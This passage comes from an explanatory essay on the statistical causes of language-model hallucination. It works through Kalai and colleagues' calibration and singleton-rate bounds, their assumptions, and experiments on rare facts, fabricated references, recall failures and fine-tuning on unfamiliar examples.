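The bound can be tight, as it is for a single stranger's birthday. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The true date is the only one it misclassifies, which makes *m* equal to ½. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

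If the model instead puts all its probability on 3 July, and 3 July is wrong, its error rate is 100%. But *q*(T) is then 1 and *p*(T) is 0, so δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero. A large δ removes the guarantee that a model will make errors, but it doesn't mean the model makes fewer.

The theorem has the same form when the model responds to prompts. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, the threshold uses the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, and |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers for any prompt divided by that smallest number of wrong ones.

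Theorem 1 applies whatever causes a model to misjudge validity. Besides missing information, Kalai and colleagues consider models that are bad at the task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" its prediction is the same whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". A closely related theorem, for questions with exactly one valid answer, shows that such a model must be wrong at least half the time when it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". That theorem does not assume calibration. Letter counting is a modern example. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly.

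### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

Theorem 1 holds for every model, including one that never errs. It supports an argument about pretraining only if pretraining keeps δ small, and the cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect this.

Suppose we take a trained model and multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor *s*, then rescale everything so that the probabilities again sum to 1. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, work out what this does to the loss. In the notation used here, the result is

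loss(*s*) = loss(1) + log(1 + (*s* − 1)*q*(T)) − *p*(T) log *s*

The last term is the gain from making the texts in T more probable, which counts only when such a text comes up. The logarithm before it is the penalty for taking that probability away from all other texts. At *s* = 1 the slope of this curve is *q*(T) − *p*(T), and its absolute value is δ.

If the model gives T a total probability of 0.6 and the true figure is 0.7, the slope is −0.1, so increasing *s* a little lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when *s* is about 1.56, which raises the model's total for these texts to 0.7. A model with a δ well above zero can therefore easily be improved. Training that keeps reducing the loss should find this improvement, provided that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The model doesn't have to learn new facts to make it, only become more or less confident overall.

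The loss in this calculation is the average over fresh text from the source, which can be high even when the loss on the training text is low. For example, a model that memorized its training set and gave everything else zero probability would have a low training loss, but its loss on fresh text would be infinite as soon as a new fact came up. When a model sees each text only once during training, every batch is fresh, so the two losses stay close. With many passes over the same text, they can diverge, which weakens the argument for a small δ.

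A small δ is a weak condition. A model that knows nothing about the language and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, since no text's probability is above the threshold. Dawid's standard for weather forecasters requires agreement at every level of probability, whereas δ compares two totals at a single threshold. Requiring so little makes the theorem stronger, because the bound applies even to models calibrated only in this minimal way. Anyone with access to the model and its training data could estimate δ by sampling texts from both and comparing the share of each sample above the threshold.

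The argument doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time. A model that does so may write an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which it can't finish truthfully unless it knows the date. But a system that composed entire documents at once to match the same text would have the same minimum error rate, because any distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-word predictions.

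Nor does it apply only to pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same loss, and there the argument leads to the same conclusion as Gao's.

### Facts that appear once

To connect the judge to the singleton rate, Kalai and colleagues define a setting of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions. The text sometimes contains the correct answer and sometimes "I don't know", in proportions that can vary by question. Both responses count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. An "I don't know" counts toward N but not as an answer.

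Theorem 3 states that any algorithm that learns from N examples will, with at least 99% probability, produce a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The main step of the proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, concerns questions for which the training data contain no information about the answer. The trained model would be the same whatever the answers were, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random *after* training. Suppose that for some stranger the judge accepts *k* of the 365 dates. The true date is equally likely to be any of them, so the judge rejects it with probability 1 − *k*/365. It also accepts, on average, a share *k*/365 of the wrong dates. Half the test cases are true dates and half are wrong ones, so the judge is wrong half the time for every value of *k*.

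On unanswered questions, 2*m* is therefore about 1, and over all questions it is at least about the missing mass, the probability that the next example will answer a question the training data never answered. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, and the version of Theorem 1 with prompts turns 2*m* into an error rate. The term 2/|E| appears because each question has two valid responses, the answer and "I don't know". The term in N accounts for the sampling error and the 99% confidence. Its general form is 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the allowed chance of failure. When γ is 0.01, the numerator is 6 ln N + 34.2, and the paper rounds 34.2 up to 35.

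Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that errs hardly more than the bound requires. It memorizes every answer in the training data. When it gets a question that the data never answer, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the text does for that question, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. Its δ is zero, and with 99% probability its error rate is at most

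sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

with |E| here the largest number of wrong answers to any question.

For birthdays, |E| is 364. Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons and δ is zero. When N is 100 million, 2/|E| is 0.5 percentage points and the sampling term is 1.5 points, so the minimum error rate is 18%. When N is one million, the sampling term grows to 11.8 points and the minimum falls to about 8%.

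| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | The simple calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The gap in the upper row arises because the bound's correction terms are large when the sample is small. It is not evidence that a model trained on less text would hallucinate less. Below about 330,000 examples, the lower bound is negative, so it is consistent with any hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues omit the correction terms when they write that a singleton rate of 20% leads to hallucination on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is reasonable for a very large corpus.

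The simple calibrated model answers every singleton correctly, because it memorized the answer from its one appearance in the training data. All its errors are on people whose birthdays never appeared there, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up. A real network may well forget a fact that appeared only once, which would add errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

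The 20% is also an average over questions as they come up in the text, where famous people are heavily overrepresented. The simple model makes no errors on people in its training data, but its answers about everyone else are wrong 364 times in 365. The error rate on a test made up entirely of private citizens would therefore be far above the singleton rate.

### What the proof assumes

Both versions of the theorem assume that the pretraining text contains no mistakes, though real pretraining text contains many. This assumption is meant to show that hallucination doesn't require false training data. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to raise the hallucination rate, since a model that matches its text will also reproduce common misconceptions. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

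The theorem depends much more on the assumption that facts have no pattern. A model that has learned to add can assess a sum that was not in its training data, and Kalai and Vempala stress that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts of this kind. Many other facts are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns such habits will make fewer errors than the theorem implies. Even a birthday is not completely arbitrary if the text elsewhere mentions a star sign or a party in June. One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins had that sandwich at Salumeria, then she has been to Salumeria. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such complications might lower the minimum hallucination rate in the real world, and they give documents containing several facts as a possible example.

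The theorem doesn't explain why models invent references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors list their work on web pages and in CVs, and indexes copy the entries, so nearly every reference should appear several times in a large corpus. The singleton rate should then be low, and the bound close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may cause these hallucinations, because a network has to fit references into the same parameters as everything else it learns.

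Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out this possibility for facts without a pattern. They assume perfect data and treat everything outside a known, finite list of facts as false, so no facts are missing. The model must give each claim a confidence score, but it has only a limited number of bits of memory per fact. Guo and Li prove that when true claims are very rare among plausible ones, the best use of that memory under cross-entropy loss is to give every fact, and some of the falsehoods, exactly the same high confidence.

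In the simplest version of Guo and Li's setting, a model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With ten bits per fact, it would accept about one falsehood in a thousand. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model would accept about a thousand of them as facts. So even if the training text contained every fact, and repeated each one, a model with too little memory could still hallucinate. Their result belongs with the pretraining explanation in that it concerns what the model has stored, but limited memory is a separate cause from the one behind the singleton bound.

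Theorem 3 also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and write that one may expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. That is right if users ask about more obscure facts than the text discusses, but the rate should be lower than the bound if they mostly ask about capitals and celebrities. The theorem also assumes that every fact has exactly one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are many ways to state a fact.

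"Calibrated" is probably the most confusing term in these theorems. It concerns the frequencies of statements in text, not the accuracy of the confidence that a model reports. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can have perfectly calibrated confidence and still hallucinate every time, if it always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. A model that always reports 0% confidence but always answers correctly never hallucinates, even though its confidence is as badly calibrated as possible. So evidence that an assistant reports its confidence accurately doesn't show that the bound applies to it, and the bound doesn't justify reporting confidence inaccurately.

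The 2023 theorem concerns calibration over the claims that a text makes, however they are worded, so it is not enough for a model to match the frequencies of individual tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are naturally calibrated on tokens, but hallucination was never a major problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish. Calibration over claims is more meaningful, but it is practically impossible to measure for a large model because any claim can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Experiments on the bound, described in the next section, therefore have to use artificial facts or indirect measures.

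### Abstention and the finished assistant

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not remove the effect. Theorem 3 allows for any number of them, and a calibrated model copies the text's rate of abstention, just as an imitator copies a demonstrator's. Suppose the model has never seen the answers to a quarter of the questions it gets, and the text answers such questions 80% of the time and abstains the other 20%. The simple calibrated model then abstains on 5% of all questions and guesses on 20%, and nearly all the guesses are wrong.

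Abstentions in the training text reduce the error rate here from about 25% to about 20%. They would remove the errors entirely only if they fell on exactly the questions that the text never answers, and no one writing a web page can ensure that.

Theorem 1 holds even for a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and so never hallucinates. Such a model is very badly calibrated against the text. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, while the phrase may appear in the text, for instance, only 5% of the time, so δ is 0.95. The judge built from this model rejects every true answer, so 2*m* is also 0.95. The two terms cancel, and the bound is no higher than zero. Kalai and colleagues discuss this case in the lecture notes, along with a perfect model that matches the source exactly. The perfect model has a δ of zero and makes no errors, because it encodes every fact and is therefore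 an almost perfect judge. No finite amount of text would be enough to train it on arbitrary facts.

A model that only repeats its training text also makes no errors. If that text leaves out facts with a total probability of 20%, the model gives them zero probability, so δ is 0.2 and again cancels the rest of the bound. All three models avoid hallucination, but only the perfect one also predicts new text well.

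Theorem 3 also implies a minimum amount of miscalibration for a truthful model. In the birthday example with 100 million training examples, a model that never errs must have a δ of at least 18%. An assistant that answers when it has seen the fact and abstains when it hasn't would have a δ of 20%, because in 20% of cases it says "I don't know" where the text would have given an answer. Developers can build such an assistant if they stop requiring the model to abstain as rarely as the text does.

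Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that their proof should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and that pretrained models may need post-training to reduce hallucination about arbitrary facts. In a December 2025 talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. A model also doesn't need to be large or knowledgeable to abstain well. Kalai and colleagues observe that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

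Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods, however. *Innovation* keeps the sparsity assumption of the 2023 framework and half of its regularity assumption, namely that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, but lets the model depart from the text's frequencies in any way. It shows that if the model gives any probability to unseen claims, nearly all of that probability will, on average, be on falsehoods. This holds whether the model spreads the probability over many unseen claims, almost all of which are false, or concentrates it on one, since it has no way to pick a true one. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucinating entirely only if it never asserts an arbitrary fact that was absent from the training data.

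Taken literally, that condition is too strict for any real network. Kalai and Vempala note that language models commonly give every possible string some positive probability, so all of them hallucinate with some tiny probability, and the rate is what matters. *Innovation* also shows that the share of a model's output made up of new arbitrary claims is very nearly the share that is false. A developer can therefore make the hallucination rate as low as they like by getting the model to make fewer such claims, whether by abstaining, looking facts up or keeping to what it has seen.

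Kalai and colleagues separately attribute the guessing that persists after post-training to tests that score an abstention as a wrong answer.

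## Whether real pretrained models behave as the proof assumes

Singletons are hard to count in an ordinary pretraining corpus, so researchers testing whether the singleton rate predicts hallucination have mostly made their own training data and chosen how often each fact appears.

### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from only the item before it. The training data were true statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each statement a random number of times and drew 10,000 statements from the resulting pool. They controlled the singleton rate by making the number of copies more or less uneven across statements. Each trained model then generated 10,000 statements, and any not in the set of true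 statements counted as hallucinations.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when the training data contained no singletons to about 50% when it contained only singletons. According to the 2023 theorem, the minimum hallucination rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from small corrections. A 50% rate on data made up only of singletons is therefore possible only if those models were badly miscalibrated, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They used the bound as a guide and didn't check it strictly, because the exact relationship varied with model type, model size and data. Their experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

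Bigram models choose the year based only on the genre, so they can also mix up two films that both appear many times in the training data. Some of the false statements probably came from this limitation rather than from missing facts.

Miao and Kearns then tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They fine-tuned four pretrained models from two older families, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less.

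The researchers also tried to make the models miscalibrated by repeating a small random share of the examples while holding the singleton rate fixed. In the main test, 27.65% of the training facts were singletons, and they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The effect depended on the architecture and on when the repetition happened.

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
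|---|---|---|
| T5 (Small and Large) | Almost no change in final hallucination | Less hallucination, by about 40% in T5-Small |
| GPT-2 (Medium and Large) | Less hallucination, by 8–10% | More hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any of the models. Miao and Kearns suspect that the difference arises because T5 processes its input in both directions, while GPT-2 processes it only from left to right. Most current assistants work like GPT-2 in this way, so the smaller reduction is probably more relevant to them.

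The 40% reduction applies to biographies that the model wrote freely, and after the repetition the model was more likely to write about facts it had learned with confidence. When the researchers instead prompted T5-Small for a particular person's details, its error rate stayed about the same, while the error rate of a copy trained without the repetition kept falling. The repetition seems to reduce errors largely by changing which facts the model writes about, so it would help little when someone asks about an obscure person.

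All the transformer tests used fine-tuning, so the statistical mechanism isn't confined to pretraining. This is expected if the mechanism comes from the cross-entropy loss, which both stages use. A developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of facts that each appear once creates the same conditions on a smaller scale. But the tests don't show how well the singleton rate predicts errors after pretraining on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

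### When some unseen claims are more plausible than others

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, repeated this kind of experiment with real scientific data and newer models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it on datasets whose singleton rates they set at values from 0% to 100%. Despite the paper's title, they did not count singletons in any model's pretraining data.

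In one task, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the geometry of a crystal with the identities of its atoms removed. It has to give the material's exact formula. A formula that wasn't in the training data can be either a hallucination or a discovery.

Under the 2023 theorem's assumptions, almost none of a model's unseen claims would be discoveries, because the theorem treats every unseen claim as equally likely to be true and nearly all of them are false. In chemistry, known materials make some new formulas much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume a "frontier" of plausible unseen claims, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on this frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every claim on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model makes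 on average one discovery per hallucination, and if the chance is 10%, it makes one discovery per nine hallucinations.

They tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the same database snapshot as the training data. Both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts. On materials added to the database later, however, hallucinations decreased as the singleton rate rose. At every rate, 98–99% of the model's output for these materials consisted of formulas absent from the training data, but a higher rate shifted some of this output from false formulas to correct ones. With 16 attempts per material, the model found 21.3% of the later materials after training without singletons and 27.8% after training on singletons alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only questions drawn from the same source as the training data, but users' questions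 often come from somewhere else.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also varied the number of passes over the training data. They measured calibration by comparing how often the model repeats a formula across its attempts with how often that formula is right. After one pass, calibration error was about the same at every singleton rate. After three or five passes, it rose with the singleton rate, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared. This is some evidence that we can't assume a model stays calibrated when it sees the same text many times.

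The experiment's definition of a singleton differs slightly from the theorem's, however. In the materials task, a singleton is a *set of elements* that appears in only one training example, so two different compounds of iron and oxygen don't count as singletons even if each formula appears only once. The results therefore concern how thinly the training data cover the types of material, as well as how often each fact occurs.

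### Confidence about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch, which let them observe hallucination before any fine-tuning. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. It learned from biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and a current location. No attribute could be inferred from the others.

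The biographies expressed each attribute in varied sentences. For every person, the researchers held out some sentence patterns for testing, so a model couldn't do well just by memorizing sentences. They measured the loss on the words that gave the attributes and compared it with the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each value is, without information about any individual.

This baseline makes overconfidence visible. If there are 100 equally common universities, a model with no knowledge of individuals does best by giving each a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it instead gives one arbitrary university 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, its average loss rises to about 6.8, because in 99 cases out of 100 it gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.1%.

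Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common different attributes were. Its loss then stayed at the baseline for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. During this plateau, it developed the attention patterns it later used to look up an attribute from a name. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in its training data. Shortly after the plateau ended, its loss on these unseen people rose above the baseline. As the model learned about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident predictions about the unseen people. It was still less confident about them than about the people in the training data, so its probabilities contained some information about which names were unfamiliar.

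This happened without any demonstrator's answers, so fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can't be necessary for hallucination. But the singleton bound doesn't explain the result either, because the model saw each of the 64,000 people repeatedly and the singleton rate must have been very low. The strangers had no chance of appearing in the training text, so the loss didn't directly train the model to be calibrated about them.

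A calibrated model would also have been wrong about nearly every unfamiliar name, but its spread-out probabilities would have shown that it was guessing. A model needs this signal to learn when to abstain, and overconfidence weakens it. John Schulman has observed that next-token predictions are generally well calibrated, but this may be true only for text like the training data and not for names the model has never seen.

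Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding people during training, much as new names keep appearing in web text, made no significant difference to overconfidence. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary pretraining causes less overconfidence by penalizing a model for being too sure about new names, though it comes from a small model and very uniform text.

They then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model learned about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people restored part of what it had lost but didn't prevent the initial drop.

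Fine-tuning on people already in the pretraining data had no such effect. In one run, the pretraining data covered 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared more often than the rest. After pretraining, the model got about half of the attributes of the other 120,000 right. Further training on those less common people raised its accuracy on them to almost 70% without a rapid collapse. The damage therefore came from training on new people and not from further training as such.

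### Frequent facts and fabricated references

The idea that models do better on frequently mentioned facts is older than the singleton bound. As *CoLoTa* (2025) recounts, Kandpal and colleagues found both correlational and causal evidence that models answer a factual question better when more pretraining documents are relevant to it. Mallen, Sun and their respective colleagues found that models are worse at remembering facts about obscure subjects. These studies support a link between frequency and accuracy, but that link doesn't show that facts appearing exactly once are a special case.

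References to publications show why this distinction matters. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Nineteen of the papers didn't exist. One invented reference, from a separate request about marketing, combined author names, a journal and title words resembling those of real publications.

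For the 81 papers that did exist, Niimi compared the details GPT-4.1 gave with the real ones. The details matched more closely for papers with more citations, and the correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. Above about 1,000 citations, the match was nearly word for word. The prompt specified a fixed format with no explanation, so the model had little room to abstain, although it could leave individual fields blank.

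In Niimi's fitted curve, the turning point between loose and nearly exact reproduction is at roughly 100 citations. The singleton rate can't account for this pattern, because a paper with that many citations is very unlikely to appear only once in the training data.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain this puzzle. That would account for references becoming gradually more accurate as a paper's citation count rises, because a network with limited capacity lowers its loss more by storing details that appear often. A reference also has many parts that can be wrong. If a model gets each of six parts right 90% of the time, independently, only 53% of its references will be fully correct.

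The reply is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly on references. The model may also have stored a reference but failed to retrieve it. A request for papers starts with a topic, while an entry in a reference list usually starts with the authors, so the request may not resemble the text the model learned from.

Somewhat older models often fabricated references. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes requests for scientific references that a model should decline. GPT-4 responded to 48% of these requests, and on average a third of the references in its responses were invented. Mistral 7B responded to 76%, and 78% of its references were invented. Some nonexistent references have since appeared in published work. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched about 740,000 citations in papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and reports around 300 papers with such references,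 which it treats as a lower bound.

### Errors about facts the training data contain

*HALoGEN* also traced false statements to training text. One test used 500 false statements about where US senators had studied. For the Llama models, the correct answer was often in C4, a public collection of web text. C4 is only a stand-in for the models' training data, which Meta has not disclosed. Still, it is hard to attribute such errors to a lack of written sources.

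Invented software packages are evidence against another of the proof's assumptions, that the training text contains no errors. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the invented package names appeared somewhere in the text that the researchers searched. Many made sense in their original setting, such as the name of a module inside someone's own project or of a package that had since gone out of use. The text may have used these names correctly, and the model then repeated them in a context where they were wrong.

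A model can also fail to use a fact it demonstrably has. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* found in 2024 that such errors occur even with mild prompts that contain no misinformation. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to study them. In its main part, the model gets the names of two similar scientists, a description that fits both, and a fact that rules out only one of them, and it has to choose the one who fits. For instance, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

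Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini helped write the questions, which may have improved its score.) When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight setups made no errors. The models could compare the scientists when given the facts but had more trouble retrieving and using the facts from memory.

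Hu and colleagues also asked the model separately about the deciding fact for each of the two scientists. In the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist, it answered both questions correctly 36% to 80% of the time, depending on the setup, and both incorrectly at most 5.5% of the time. In the remaining cases it answered only one correctly, so a gap in its knowledge may still have contributed to a fair number of errors.

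Hu and colleagues think the models make these errors because a frequent association in the training text, such as one between a scientist and an award or institution, can outweigh a less frequent one that the question calls for. They have no direct evidence of this because they couldn't inspect the models' training data. A preference for famous names alone doesn't explain the errors, since every setup made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two.

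In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) controlled the data by training small transformers from scratch on paths through artificial networks of connected points. Later in training, the models began to skip intermediate points on frequently traveled routes, inventing direct connections that did not exist. Their errors also tended to involve points with many connections. This shows that too much repetition of some material can itself produce falsehoods, at least in a very simplified setting.

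TrapQA also includes 500 everyday choices for which the prompt supplies the deciding information. A related question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the everyday choices ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. A missing fact about the world can hardly explain these errors, but they are closer to bad advice than to the invented birthdays that the theorem covers.

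The scientist questions also differ from ordinary use because the researchers selected pairs of scientists who were easy to confuse and made the models pick one, without the option to abstain. The results show that models can make errors despite having the relevant knowledge, but Hu and colleagues say they don't measure how common such errors are in practice.

### How many errors rare facts can explain

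No study appears to have measured what share of errors on common benchmarks comes from rare facts. The closest figure comes from Calderon and colleagues, whose test separates facts a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but can't recall. Even when they could reason first, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer reliably on 11–12% of the facts. For GPT-5.2, more than 70% of such failures involved facts it had stored, so less than 30% involved facts it hadn't stored during pretraining. That share was even smaller in stronger models.

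Small models store far fewer facts than large ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Missing facts could therefore explain most of a small model's hallucinations but only a minority of a large model's, even if both were trained on similar text.

Rarity matters for recall too. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

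Multiplying these figures gives the share of facts that the model both stored and could recall, about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Most of this 24-point gap came from recall. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

Other evidence also suggests that the facts were stored but hard to recall. In reasoning models, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the answer was listed among several choices, reversed questions were no harder than the others for most models. In an August 2026 account of the work, Calderon and a co-author conclude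 that the bottleneck is shifting from acquiring knowledge to using it.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily extend to all hallucinations. Even a fact on a little-visited Wikipedia page is better documented than a stranger's birthday. The test therefore leaves out most of the arbitrary, barely recorded facts for which the singleton bound is highest, and a benchmark of such facts would probably give nearly the opposite split.

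The figure of less than 30% doesn't estimate the singleton effect either. It includes any facts that the network failed to store even though the training text repeated them, and the theorem doesn't cover those facts. It also excludes facts that the network stored but can't recall because they were rare.

A direct measurement would need a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could count how often each fact in a benchmark appears in that data, then compare the rates of false answers and abstentions for facts that appear never, once and many times. *HALoGEN* did part of this by searching training text for the facts that models got wrong, but it recorded only whether a fact was present, not how often it appeared.

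## What models learn from demonstrations that exceed their knowledge

The imitation argument depends on the claim that a model fine-tuned to answer some questions beyond its knowledge will also answer others. Researchers test this by fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples, meaning ones whose answers the base model hasn't learned. They vary the answers in these examples, then observe how the model responds to new questions beyond its knowledge.

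### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from how hard each example is to learn. A base model already links a familiar question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link. An unfamiliar question has no such link, but the model can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples as a group. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess":

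blind guess = the distribution *P* that minimizes Σᵢ loss(*P*, answerᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. The same *P* has to serve for all of them, so it can't depend on the question. Under the cross-entropy loss, it gives each answer the share it has among those examples. This is Gao's average over hidden information again, for a model that can see nothing relevant. The hypothesis is that a model learns the blind guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

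They tested this first on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, using Meta's Llama 2 7B as the base model. A question counted as familiar if the base model, given a few worked examples, put a probability of at least about 70% on the correct letter. Half of the fine-tuning questions were familiar. In one version of the data, the correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to the familiar ones were still spread evenly over all four letters. A model that can't tell which answers to the unfamiliar questions are correct can then cut its loss on them from 1.39 to 0.69 by splitting its probability evenly between B and C.

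Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar new questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even data drifted toward giving each letter 25%, while the other drifted toward 50% B and 50% C. The new questions were unrelated to the training questions, except that the base model was bad at both.

The next experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained one copy of the model on the correct answer to every question. For another copy, they replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For a control, they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions.

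The copy trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The copy trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead, and still answered most familiar questions correctly. The control also abstained, but no more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Kang and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper adds tests on Mistral 7B, with similar results. Both versions graph these shifts without stating percentages, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

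### What relabeling can and can't establish

The TriviaQA experiment is about as close to a causal test as the imitation argument has. The base model and the questions stay the same and only the demonstrated answers change, so any difference in how the copies treat new questions must come from those answers. The control also rules out that the model abstains more just because it has seen the phrase "I don't know" more often. Comparing the error rates of two finished assistants reveals little about any one cause, because they usually differ in base model, data and every stage of post-training.

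However, relabeling both removes an answer that the model couldn't have known and adds a demonstration of abstaining. Perhaps the base model already guessed before fine-tuning and the new labels corrected it, so the original answers needn't have taught it to guess. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change one without the other.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that the added demonstrations matter a lot. They estimated which fine-tuning examples most affect abstention in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then modified 2.5% of the training data. Replacing the selected answers with abstentions made the models abstain more on questions without a reliable answer, while replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

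One of the selected examples asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the demonstrated answer compared them anyway. If answers like this were the main reason the model learned to guess, deleting them should have helped. But the other 97.5% of the data remained, and it probably included many confident answers to unfamiliar questions. The main test also used questions with no documented or agreed answer, unlike the trivia questions Kang and colleagues used.

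Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar answers. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3 4B, on about 3,500 prompts with answers written by volunteers. To find out which claims in those answers the base model knew, they turned each claim into five questions and sampled two replies from the base model to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions got a supporting reply and no more than two got a contradicting one. By this standard, 21% of the factual claims in this ordinary fine-tuning set were unfamiliar to the base model.

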